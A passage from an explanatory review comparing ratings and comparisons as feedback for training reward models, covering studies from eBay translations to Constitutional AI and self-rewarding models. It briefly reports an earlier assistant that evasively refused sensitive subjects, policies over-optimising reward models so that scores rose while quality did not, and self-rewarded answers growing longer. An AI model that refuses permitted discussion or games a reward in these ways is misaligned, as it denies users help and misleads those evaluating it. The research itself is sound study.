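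The ratings were almost unrelated to translation quality. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers' (Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). One translated title, for bean seeds, got one star from shoppers and an average of 4.66 from the experts. The site had never explained what the stars meant, and the researchers suspected that some shoppers were rating the product, the photo or their purchase. But the experts, who were given written instructions, also barely agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Product titles are mostly strings of keywords, which makes it hard to say what a good translation is.

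The researchers then trained a translation model on the ratings and scored its translations with BLEU, an automatic measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| Star ratings shuffled at random between titles | 28.2 |
| Star ratings plus a reward model | 28.4 |
| Imitating only the five-star translations | 34.4 |
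| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all the translations | 34.5 |

Training on real ratings worked no better than training on shuffled ones. Imitating five-star translations helped a great deal, but imitating a random selection helped about as much. The improvement came from showing the model translated product titles, which it had never seen before, and not from the ratings. Without the two random controls, the researchers could easily have credited the ratings with a six-point gain.

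The run with a reward model is an early case of over-optimisation. The predicted rating rose by 1.49 points from 53.9, but BLEU stayed the same and a measure of the edits needed to correct a translation got worse. The reward model gave high scores to translations with serious faults.

The training method itself worked when the team replaced the stars with automatic scores based on human translations. The same two reward-based methods then raised BLEU to 30.2 and 31.1, and shuffling the scores removed the gain. The team also learned from shoppers' behavior without asking for ratings. If someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the model for using the words in that person's search. The share of translated words that matched the search rose to 68%, from 63% when the model only imitated the translations, although BLEU hardly changed.

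### Eight hundred carefully rated translations

The eBay result left open whether human scores were too unreliable in general or only in that setting. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) therefore collected a small set of judgments under better conditions. They translated each of 400 German sentences from TED talks into English with two models, one trained on general text and one adapted to talks. They chose sentences whose two translations were similar in length but differed in quality.

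Sixteen university students who were fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Another 14 saw the same translations as 400 pairs and chose the better one of each pair or said they had no preference. The researchers showed a quarter of the material twice to check each person's consistency. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

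| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | Not possible |
| Most consistent raters only | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |
| After removing the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Comparing translations was no more reliable than rating them. The students who compared were more consistent with themselves and found the task slightly easier, but with so few people, the difference in consistency was not statistically significant. Raters found it hard to weigh different kinds of error against each other, or to score a long sentence with a single serious mistake. Those comparing struggled when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

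Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, later cited the figures 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that ratings are more reliable than comparisons for translation. Ratings have that advantage only after they are standardised and half or more of the participants are dropped. If the disputed items are dropped instead, comparisons are more reliable. A fairer reading is that ratings are easier to clean, because developers can standardise them.

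The team then trained a regression reward model on the standardised, averaged ratings and a Bradley-Terry reward model on the comparisons. Eight hundred translations are too few to train a neural network, so they added 90,000 machine translations of other texts with automatic scores. On new translations, the regression model's predictions had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the number of edits needed, compared with −0.13 for the Bradley-Terry model. The sign is negative because better translations need fewer edits. Both correlations are weak, but they were enough to improve the translation model:

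| Source of reward | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on the 8 most consistent raters | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on automatic scores of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Automatic score for every new translation | 32.5 |

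Using the ratings directly helped least, because the model could learn only from the 800 translations that people had rated. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence add that direct rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 can't discourage bad translations unless the method subtracts an average reward.

Inconsistency in the human ratings lowered BLEU surprisingly little. Training on error-free automatic scores of the same translations gave 28.2 BLEU, only 0.1 more than training on the human ratings, while an unlimited supply of automatic scores gave 32.5. This suggests that the number of scored translations was the main constraint. Dropping inconsistent raters raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51 but didn't raise BLEU, possibly because it also left less data.

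The gain of 1.1 points shows that training on a few hundred rated outputs can work, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the human ratings. The researchers took about 80% of the reward models' training examples from the automatically scored set, and those scores were a version of BLEU, which they also used to evaluate the result. They don't report a run with the automatic scores alone, or one with shuffled ratings like the control in the eBay study. They also didn't ask people whether the final translations were better.

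### Summaries that people preferred

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) first checked whether ROUGE, the automatic score that researchers usually trained summarisers to raise at the time, matched human opinion. ROUGE counts how many words and phrases from a human-written summary also appear in the machine's version. They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with four machine summaries and one human summary per article. Five online workers had rated each summary's overall quality as −1, 0 or 1, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

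The rank correlation between ROUGE and the human ratings was only 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE. The team called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two for its article. About 60% of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good did not meet this standard. ROUGE is much better at ranking whole systems, because errors on individual summaries average out over many articles. Reinforcement learning doesn't benefit from this averaging in the same way, since it rewards or penalises each summary separately.

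The team then trained reward models on the human ratings. The best one used BERT, an early language model, to convert the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small neural network to turn these into a score. It didn't need a human-written summary for comparison. On articles it hadn't seen, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.505 when the team trained it on pairs of summaries and 0.487 when they used regression. Both were far higher than ROUGE's correlation, but 44% of the summaries the model scored as good were not.

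They used the pair-trained version as the reward for two summarisers. The first selects sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 3, along with those of two earlier systems:

| System | Reward in training | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating | Rated best (ties included) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned from human ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70% |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33% |
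| ExtAbsRL, sentence selection only | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 7% |

The order of the three systems by ROUGE is the reverse of their order by human rating. ExtAbsRL wrote longer summaries, which tends to raise ROUGE, and sometimes repeated information, which readers disliked. But the systems differ in more than their rewards, so the difference in human ratings can't all be attributed to the reward. NeuralTD also received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, and the researchers had set the size of that bonus by reading the resulting summaries.

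In a second, cleaner experiment, the team trained the full version of ExtAbsRL, which also rephrases the sentences it selects, once with ROUGE and once with the learned reward. Three people compared the results on 20 articles. The average rating was 1.75 out of 3 with ROUGE and 2.20 with the learned reward. The learned-reward version was rated higher on 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE version on 15%. The learned reward lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2. The sample was small, but the difference in ratings was statistically significant.

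The learned reward did not prevent factual errors. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, turned up late, but a summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The reward influenced only which sentences the system selected, so it couldn't correct the part of the system that rewrote them. The workers' ratings of overall quality also gave the reward model no separate information about accuracy.

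### Why the two studies favoured different losses

Regression did better in the translation study and training on pairs did better in the summarisation study, but the two studies compared different things. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected ratings and comparisons from separate groups of people, so their result depends on the feedback as well as the loss. They could standardise the ratings but not the comparisons, and the 800 translations gave the regression model 800 examples but the Bradley-Terry model only 400 pairs. Böhm and colleagues made their pairs from the ratings. Five summaries of an article form ten pairs, so 2,500 rated summaries became up to 5,000 pairs. Each summary's score was the average of five people's ratings, so the pairs were probably less noisy than single judgments.

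However, differences between raters can't be the whole explanation, because regression also did better in the translation study when both reward models learned from the same automatic scores, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.13. How each study tested its reward models probably mattered too. Böhm and colleagues wanted to identify the best summaries of an article, and they think the pairwise loss succeeded because it trains the model directly to rank. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler ranked translations of different sentences against each other. A Bradley-Terry model never learns to do this, because its scores are comparable only within one prompt.

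The same weakness may have affected the translation model's training. Unlike GRPO, the translation study subtracted a running average over all sentences, so an offset shared by all translations of one sentence would have remained, making them all look good or all look bad.

Neither result shows which loss is better for training a policy. The gap was 0.3 BLEU in the translation study and 0.018 in rank correlation for the best model in the summarisation study. Böhm and colleagues also never trained a summariser with the regression version of their reward.

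## Are people's scores or their comparisons the better signal?

Neither is better for every purpose. People can compare two outputs without agreeing on a scale, but a comparison doesn't record how much better one output is. When NVIDIA collected both kinds of judgment from the same raters, a reward model trained on ratings did about as well as one trained on comparisons, provided the raters also said how strong each preference was. A model trained on both did slightly better.

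### Why researchers chose comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players on human comparisons. A rater watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Each comparison usually took three to five seconds. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned from the raters' choices while the agent trained on the model's scores. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to score with a formula.

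They used comparisons mainly because people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the robots. They report this observation without measurements. It doesn't hold everywhere, since raters in the translation experiment described earlier agreed about equally well on ratings and comparisons.

The paper does test comparisons against scores, but with feedback from a program instead of people. The program knew the true reward and supplied either the total reward of each clip or a choice between two clips. On the robotics tasks, learning from choices worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, which made exact totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the team effectively kept only the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better. The experiment therefore tests how easily a reward model learns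 from each signal, but not how reliably people provide it.

Raters also make careless mistakes when comparing, even on obvious pairs. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, one wrong answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, which pulls the two scores strongly together. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any choice then never falls below 5%, so a single mistake can't add more than 3.0 to the loss.

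In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the same approach at OpenAI to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. They justify collecting comparisons rather than ratings in one footnote, which cites a 2019 paper on evaluating dialogue. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons wrote summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. But the team didn't train a model on ratings, so the result doesn't show that comparisons were the better choice. Using comparisons also didn't prevent over-optimisation. When the team trained policies harder against an earlier reward model, the reward model's predictions eventually became negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

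Stiennon and colleagues also collected more than simple comparisons. Workers marked their confidence on a nine-point scale running from one summary to the other, although the loss used only which side they chose. The team asked for ratings from 1 to 7 to evaluate the finished models in more detail. It also used ratings for summaries of news articles, because the models' summaries differed too much in length to compare directly. Written instructions gave raters reference points, such as a maximum of 5 for accuracy if a summary made any claim that wasn't in the post. However, the best model's summaries of Reddit posts got the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, and that score couldn't distinguish between them.

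*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the continued use of comparisons to their simplicity and their natural fit with models of choice such as Bradley-Terry. It also warns that raters may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, which can happen whether they give scores or comparisons.

### What a comparison leaves out

Comparisons favour the option that wins most often, even if it wins narrowly and loses badly. Suppose ten children read two explanations of why the sky is blue. Explanation P is worth 6 out of 10 to every child, while explanation Q is worth 5 to six of them and 10 to the other four. P wins six of the ten comparisons, although Q has the higher average score, 7 compared with 6.

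| | Worth to six children | Worth to four children | Average | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Q | 5 | 10 | 7 | 40% |

Training on the average rating would make Q more probable. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the children's choices would score P higher than Q by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41, so training on its scores would make P more probable. In the choices, each of the four children who gain a great deal from Q counts no more than a child who slightly prefers P.

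The same effect can hide rare disasters. Suppose one piece of medical advice is worth 7 to nine patients in ten but is dangerous, and worth 0, to the tenth. Its average value is 6.3, yet it wins 90% of comparisons against advice worth 6.5 to everyone. Average ratings would reveal the problem if raters recognised the danger, but a rater who exaggerates has more influence on an average than on a count of choices.

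Comparisons within prompts also can't always show which of two models is better overall. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with a simple case. It concludes that no method can guarantee the best model from such data. Suppose one model explains the sky slightly better and another gives much better advice about a dose of medicine. Each model wins one comparison. Someone who cares mostly about science lessons should choose the first model, and someone who cares mostly about medicine should choose the second, but both people would make the same two comparisons. A training method would therefore return the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them.

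Ratings can supply the missing information. If the first model's answers score 9 and 2 and the second model's score 8 and 8, the averages are 5.5 and 8. This works only if the scale also reflects how much each answer matters. A rater who judges each answer only by how well it does its own task might give both a dull poem and a dangerous dose a 2, and both would then lower the average equally, even though the dose is a more serious failure.

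Raters could also compare answers to different prompts, such as an answer about the sky and an answer about medicine. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, Sun and colleagues show that such pairs differ more in quality on average than pairs from a single prompt, so raters should label more of them correctly. In one calculation, only 67.5% of labels for single-prompt pairs are correct when the spread in quality is about as large as the rater's noise. Their proof that mixing prompts improves the labels assumes that the quality of answers to a prompt follows a symmetric distribution with one peak. It also assumes that comparing answers to different prompts is no harder than comparing answers to the same prompt, which may not be true for people.

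### Do ratings predict which answer people choose?

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons measure the same thing by checking how often the higher-rated answer won the comparison. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. GPT-3.5 rated about 24,600 answers from 1 to 7 and compared about 46,500 pairs. For 500 of these pairs, 13 hired online workers also rated the answers one at a time and another 13 compared them, with four workers judging each item.

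The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, counting two equal ratings as a tie. They then checked whether the result matched the direct comparison, using the combined judgments of three workers. It didn't match for 59.4% of pairs judged by people and 58% of pairs judged by GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures, but its detailed results give them this way round.)

These figures count a tie against a choice as a full disagreement. Adding up the published results separates ties from reversals:

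| Ratings set against comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

About three quarters of the disagreement among people, and 85% of GPT-3.5's, involves a tie. Ties were likely on the rating scale because about 80% of answers scored above 4 and people often gave a 7. The workers who compared answers could choose "equal", but were instructed on the form to use it sparingly. GPT-3.5 had no such option. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the team recorded a tie if its choice changed. Its choice changed for 47.1% of pairs, so many of its "ties" came from the order of the answers, not from a judgment that they were equally good.

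The remaining disagreement is still serious, even with ties set aside. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Chance alone would give 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, including the accidental matches that frequent ties would produce, is only 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

For people, much of the mismatch may come from having different workers rate and compare. Bansal and colleagues measured how well people agreed on the same task by checking one worker's comparison against the majority of three others. Agreement averaged 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called the pair equal. Under the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so the workers who rated matched the workers who compared about as well as one comparing worker matched three others.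 The test isn't exact, because combining three judgments on each side should reduce noise, but it suggests that ordinary disagreement between people explains much of the 59.4%. That disagreement can't explain GPT-3.5's 58%, since the same model made both kinds of judgment. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs.

The study also measured how closely GPT-3.5 matched people:

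| Task | One worker against three others | GPT-3.5 against the same three |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, average difference on the 1 to 7 scale | 1.08 points | 0.9 points |
| Comparisons, agreement with half a point for a tie against a choice | 62.7% | 60.5% |

GPT-3.5's ratings were closer to the group's average than a fourth person's were. This may be partly because it gave most answers a 5 or a 6. A rater who stays near the most common scores is rarely far from the average, even without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The two rows use different units, so they don't show whether people agree more on ratings or comparisons.

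One example suggests why rating and comparing can give different results. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question following strict rules about its length and the names in it, and both answers broke the rules. Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the second, one because it was more like a riddle and the first was boring. The workers who rated them separately gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly citing the broken rules. It seems that people checked an answer against the instructions when they saw it alone, but focused on how the answers differed when they saw a pair. It is unclear whether this pattern is general. The paper's abstract gives a different explanation, that people care more about accuracy when they compare.

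The team also collected ratings with both answers in view. When converted into choices, these ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing another answer may change the score even when the scale stays the same, but without a second round of separate ratings, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was ordinary noise.

### Each kind of feedback favours its own models

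These differences carried over into training. Bansal and colleagues trained a regression reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and a Bradley-Terry reward model on its comparisons, leaving out ties. They had too few human judgments for training, so they used people only as evaluators. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. They then measured how often the selected answers beat those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, counting a tie as half a win.

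When people compared the answers, a random answer from Alpaca won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model gained 5 points over Alpaca and the comparisons-trained model gained 4.3. The comparisons-trained model's 5.9-point lead under comparison is substantial, but the ratings-trained model's 0.7-point lead under rating could be chance on 553 prompts.

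The effect was clearer in several tests with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The win rates against DaVinci-003 were as follows:

| Experiment | Evaluation | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, with smaller reward models | Comparisons | 43.9% | 47.3% |
| | Ratings | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Same, with the ratings turned into pairs | Comparisons | 45% | 47.3% |
| | Ratings | 46% | 42.0% |
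| Fine-tuning Alpaca on the selected answers | Comparisons | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| | Ratings | 44.0% | 43.0% |

In the second experiment, both reward models used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the difference must come from the judgments, not the loss. The advantage shrank to about one point when the team fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers. GPT-3.5 both supplied the training data and did the evaluation here, which could amplify any bias toward its own way of judging.

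Researchers should therefore be careful when using a single test to compare training methods. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which produced many of the results described earlier, evaluate models by comparing their answers. These tests may favor models trained on comparisons, even if people reading one answer at a time would rate all the models equally.

### When the same raters give both

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had the same people give both kinds of feedback. Raters scored each of two answers to a prompt on the five attributes from *HelpSteer2*, then chose between them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid. Three to five people judged each pair. The team averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result to a whole number.

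Preferences closely matched the gaps in helpfulness ratings, with a Pearson correlation of 0.90 (1 means a perfect straight-line relationship). The gap was three or four points for 93.4% of strong preferences and one point for 58.0% of slight preferences. Comparisons also revealed differences that the five-step scale missed, as in the 45.5% of equally rated pairs mentioned earlier.

Wang and colleagues used these judgments to train reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, where a model has to give the better of two answers the higher score. Three of its four categories are Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

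| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Bradley-Terry on the choices alone | 91.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, using strength of preference | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Same, with extrapolation | 94.1% | 85.7% | 95.1% | 98.1% |

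Extrapolation means moving the model's parameters a little further in the direction in which training had already changed them.

Regression did well even though RewardBench tests choices between pairs, which should suit a model trained on comparisons. Weighting pairs by strength of preference helped the Bradley-Terry model, but starting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model from the regression model, without using strength, gave the same score of 92.7%. Ratings and strength may therefore supply some of the same information that plain comparisons lack. Alternatively, the regression model may just have been a better starting point, since the untrained reward model begins with a high loss. The differences are small, and a higher RewardBench score doesn't guarantee a better policy.

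The ratings and comparisons in this study match well, but those in *Peering Through Preferences* barely matched. The most important difference is probably who gave them. NVIDIA's raters scored both answers and then compared them, so their judgments shared the same reading of the prompt and the same opinion of what makes an answer good. They may also have wanted to be consistent, since choosing the answer they had just rated lower would look like a mistake. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal and colleagues had different workers do the two tasks, and those who gave ratings saw each answer alone.

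The NVIDIA team also ignored outlying preferences and removed the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar raters differed by more than two points before computing the correlation. Its pairs may also have been easier to judge, because the answers came from models of varying strength, while Alpaca-7B wrote both answers in every pair in the earlier study.

The two studies also measured agreement differently. If a rater gives two answers the same score and then slightly prefers one, *Peering Through Preferences* counts that as a complete disagreement. The same case hardly lowers the correlation reported in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, because a correlation depends most on pairs with large gaps. The percentages in *HelpSteer2-Preference* imply that roughly a fifth of its pairs had a tie in one kind of judgment and a winner in the other, compared with 45% for people in *Peering Through Preferences*.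 So the studies' results do differ, but by less than a correlation of 0.90 and a disagreement rate of 60% suggest.

Both results can therefore be right. A rater's scores for two answers can largely agree with the same rater's choice between them, but scores that one group gives to answers shown separately poorly predict what another group will choose. Developers who want to combine the two kinds of data should collect both from the same raters, with both answers in view. However, these ratings might not match what people think of an answer on its own, which is how users normally see it.

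### What an average of raters hides

Developers usually combine several people's judgments into one number, whether they collect scores or comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, the preferences −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0. The team excluded every pair whose average rounded to 0, 22% of the total, because an average near zero gave little confidence that either answer was better. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from a moderate 0.489 in the raw preferences to 0.843 after the first round of cleaning and 0.878 after this exclusion.

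Excluding disputed pairs makes sense if mistakes cause the disagreement, and Stiennon and colleagues found signs that mistakes caused some of it. Their workers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of summaries. Agreement among researchers was about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Taking the majority choice of three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But removing uncertain judgments or the workers who agreed least didn't improve the reward model. The team normally collected one judgment per pair because it preferred more pairs to more reliable labels.

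Other disagreements reflect differences in what people want. A child may prefer a short explanation of the sky and a parent a more detailed one, and neither is mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested whether reward models detect such cases. Bradley-Terry models estimated the probability that the chosen answer was better, and regression models predicted the gap between the two scores. Both kinds of model gave similar results for disputed pairs and for pairs on which people largely agreed, even when trained on every rater's judgment. The models tested included the reward model NVIDIA released with *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A policy trained on such scores can learn to favour one side of a dispute as strongly as it favours a correct answer over a wrong one.

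The average also can't tell a developer whether an answer pleases everyone moderately or divides them. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, propose choosing between answers by looking at the whole spread of ratings. They replace the average with a more cautious value:

V = −(1 ÷ c) × log(average of e^(−c × rating))

Here c sets the level of caution. Low ratings have the greatest effect on V, so an answer that some people dislike loses value even if others love it. For explanation P, which every child rated 6, V is always 6. Explanation Q has an average of 7, but its value depends on c:

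| Caution (c) | Value of P | Value of Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (the ordinary average) | 6 | 7 | Q |
| 0.1 | 6 | 6.71 | Q |
| 1 | 6 | 5.51 | P |

With several ratings per answer, developers can decide how much weight to give the children who like Q least. The children's choices alone, 60% for P and 40% for Q, aren't enough to calculate either value.

Zou and colleagues apply this rule after a model has written several answers, so it requires no further training. They report less disagreement, fewer very poor results and competitive average quality. But developers rarely have several human ratings for each new answer, so the method usually estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's scores change under small perturbations. Its mathematical guarantees for human ratings don't fully apply to these estimates.

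## How did AI models take over from human raters?

AI models replaced human raters one kind of judgment at a time. In 2022, Anthropic used a model's comparisons instead of people's to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 score about 256,000 answers for a public dataset, and in 2024 a team at Meta trained a model on scores the model itself had given. Google researchers compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback and found that people liked them about equally. The models in these studies are now far out of date, so we can infer little about current AI judges from their figures.

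### Comparing answers for harm

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant on two sets of comparisons. People judged which answer was more helpful in 135,296 comparisons, and a language model judged which was less harmful in 182,831.

The work began with a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. This model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then criticised and rewrote each answer, and the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two new answers to each prompt. The "constitution" of the title is a set of 16 written principles. A separate feedback model received both answers and one of these principles, chosen at random, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. Under one principle, it picked the answer that a wise, ethical, polite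 and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The team trained a reward model to reproduce the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two options, rather than a plain choice of A or B. As in the earlier example of the ten children, a 60% preference for A puts its Bradley-Terry score 0.41 points above B's, whereas a 99% preference puts it 4.6 points above. This difference mattered when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, because the reasoning usually ended by naming an answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Policies trained on these labels learned to give extreme responses. They behaved better when the team limited every label to between 40% and 60%.

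Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harm partly because tens of thousands of labels reveal little about what a model is learning, whereas anyone can read 16 principles. Developers can also change the goal by rewriting a principle, without paying people to label everything again. The team wanted a way to supervise models that may one day outperform people. It also wanted to avoid a problem with Anthropic's earlier assistant, which often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The team kept using human labels for helpfulness. It could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities, but wanted to show that the method works without human labels for harm.

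Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. This doesn't prove that the AI labels were more accurate, because the test compared two sets of instructions as well as two kinds of rater. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only which answer was less harmful, which favoured evasion. It told workers in the final test to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless.

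Policies trained for too long on the AI labels became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

People did give scores in this project, but only for evaluation. Workers who had tried to provoke harmful answers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic trained a model to predict these ratings by regression and used its predictions to track harm during training, not as a reward.

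### Scoring answers for a public dataset

Anthropic's AI labels compared answers on a single quality. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected scores on several qualities. They took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and sampled four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. Using written guidelines that described what each score meant, GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. In separate requests, it also wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score.

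The four detailed scores are not scalar scores in the strict sense, because Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt at once to keep its standard from shifting between requests. GPT-4 gave the overall score to each answer separately, and this score was slightly less useful. A reward model trained on it correctly predicted 69.9% of human choices across four datasets, compared with 71.0% for one trained on the average of the detailed scores. The gap was widest, 62.0% against 65.2%, on questions from WebGPT, a dataset neither model had trained on. The detailed scores may have worked better because they split quality into four aspects or because GPT-4 saw the answers side by side. The experiment changed both, so the two effects can't be separated.

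UltraRM, the better of these two reward models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on UltraFeedback, converted into pairs, and on human comparisons from three other datasets. A version trained on UltraFeedback alone predicted 66.8% of human choices across four test datasets, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model tested on all four. Adding the human comparisons improved accuracy only on the three datasets they came from. On WebGPT, the fourth, accuracy stayed at about 65%.

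The team then used UltraRM as the reward to train UltraLM, a chat model, with PPO. Its average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Since GPT-4 had also supplied the training scores, the team asked three people to judge some of the same pairs. On the 266 pairs where at least two of them agreed, the win rates of the trained model were as follows:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
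|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Cui and colleagues describe the human results as mostly consistent with GPT-4's. This is true of the averages, where differences on individual datasets largely cancel out. GPT-4 rated the model 15 points higher than people did on UltraChat and 11 points lower on Evol-Instruct. The samples are small, so some of the difference could be chance.

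In a wider check, three students judged 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with a student about as often as another student did. It matched the students' majority vote on 68.6% of pairs. Only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, however. The students also chose between answers without scoring them, so the check doesn't show whether a score of 4 from GPT-4 means the same as a 4 from a person. This matters because Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and choices often disagree even when the same model gives both.

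Other developers soon copied the approach. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists Zephyr, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 among the open models trained on such data. The UltraFeedback recipe it describes pairs the highest-scoring of four answers with one of the other three at random and discards the size of the gap between their scores.

### A model that scores its own answers

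The rater in UltraFeedback was a fixed model from another company. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead used the model they were training as its own rater, hoping that its judging would improve along with its writing.

They started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and two small sets of examples. The first was 3,200 conversations written by people. The other was 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written these scores, and the team kept only those that put the answers in the same order as human rankings. Each round of training then had four steps:

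1. The model writes four answers to a new prompt.
2. It scores each answer separately from 0 to 5, adding a point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the team averages the results.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

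These are scalar scores in the strict sense, but training uses only their order. For the answers about the sky, D and A would form a pair, and B and C would go unused. The team also tried adding only high-scoring answers to the training data, which didn't help.

| | Before self-scoring | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
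| Pairs put in the same order as by people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

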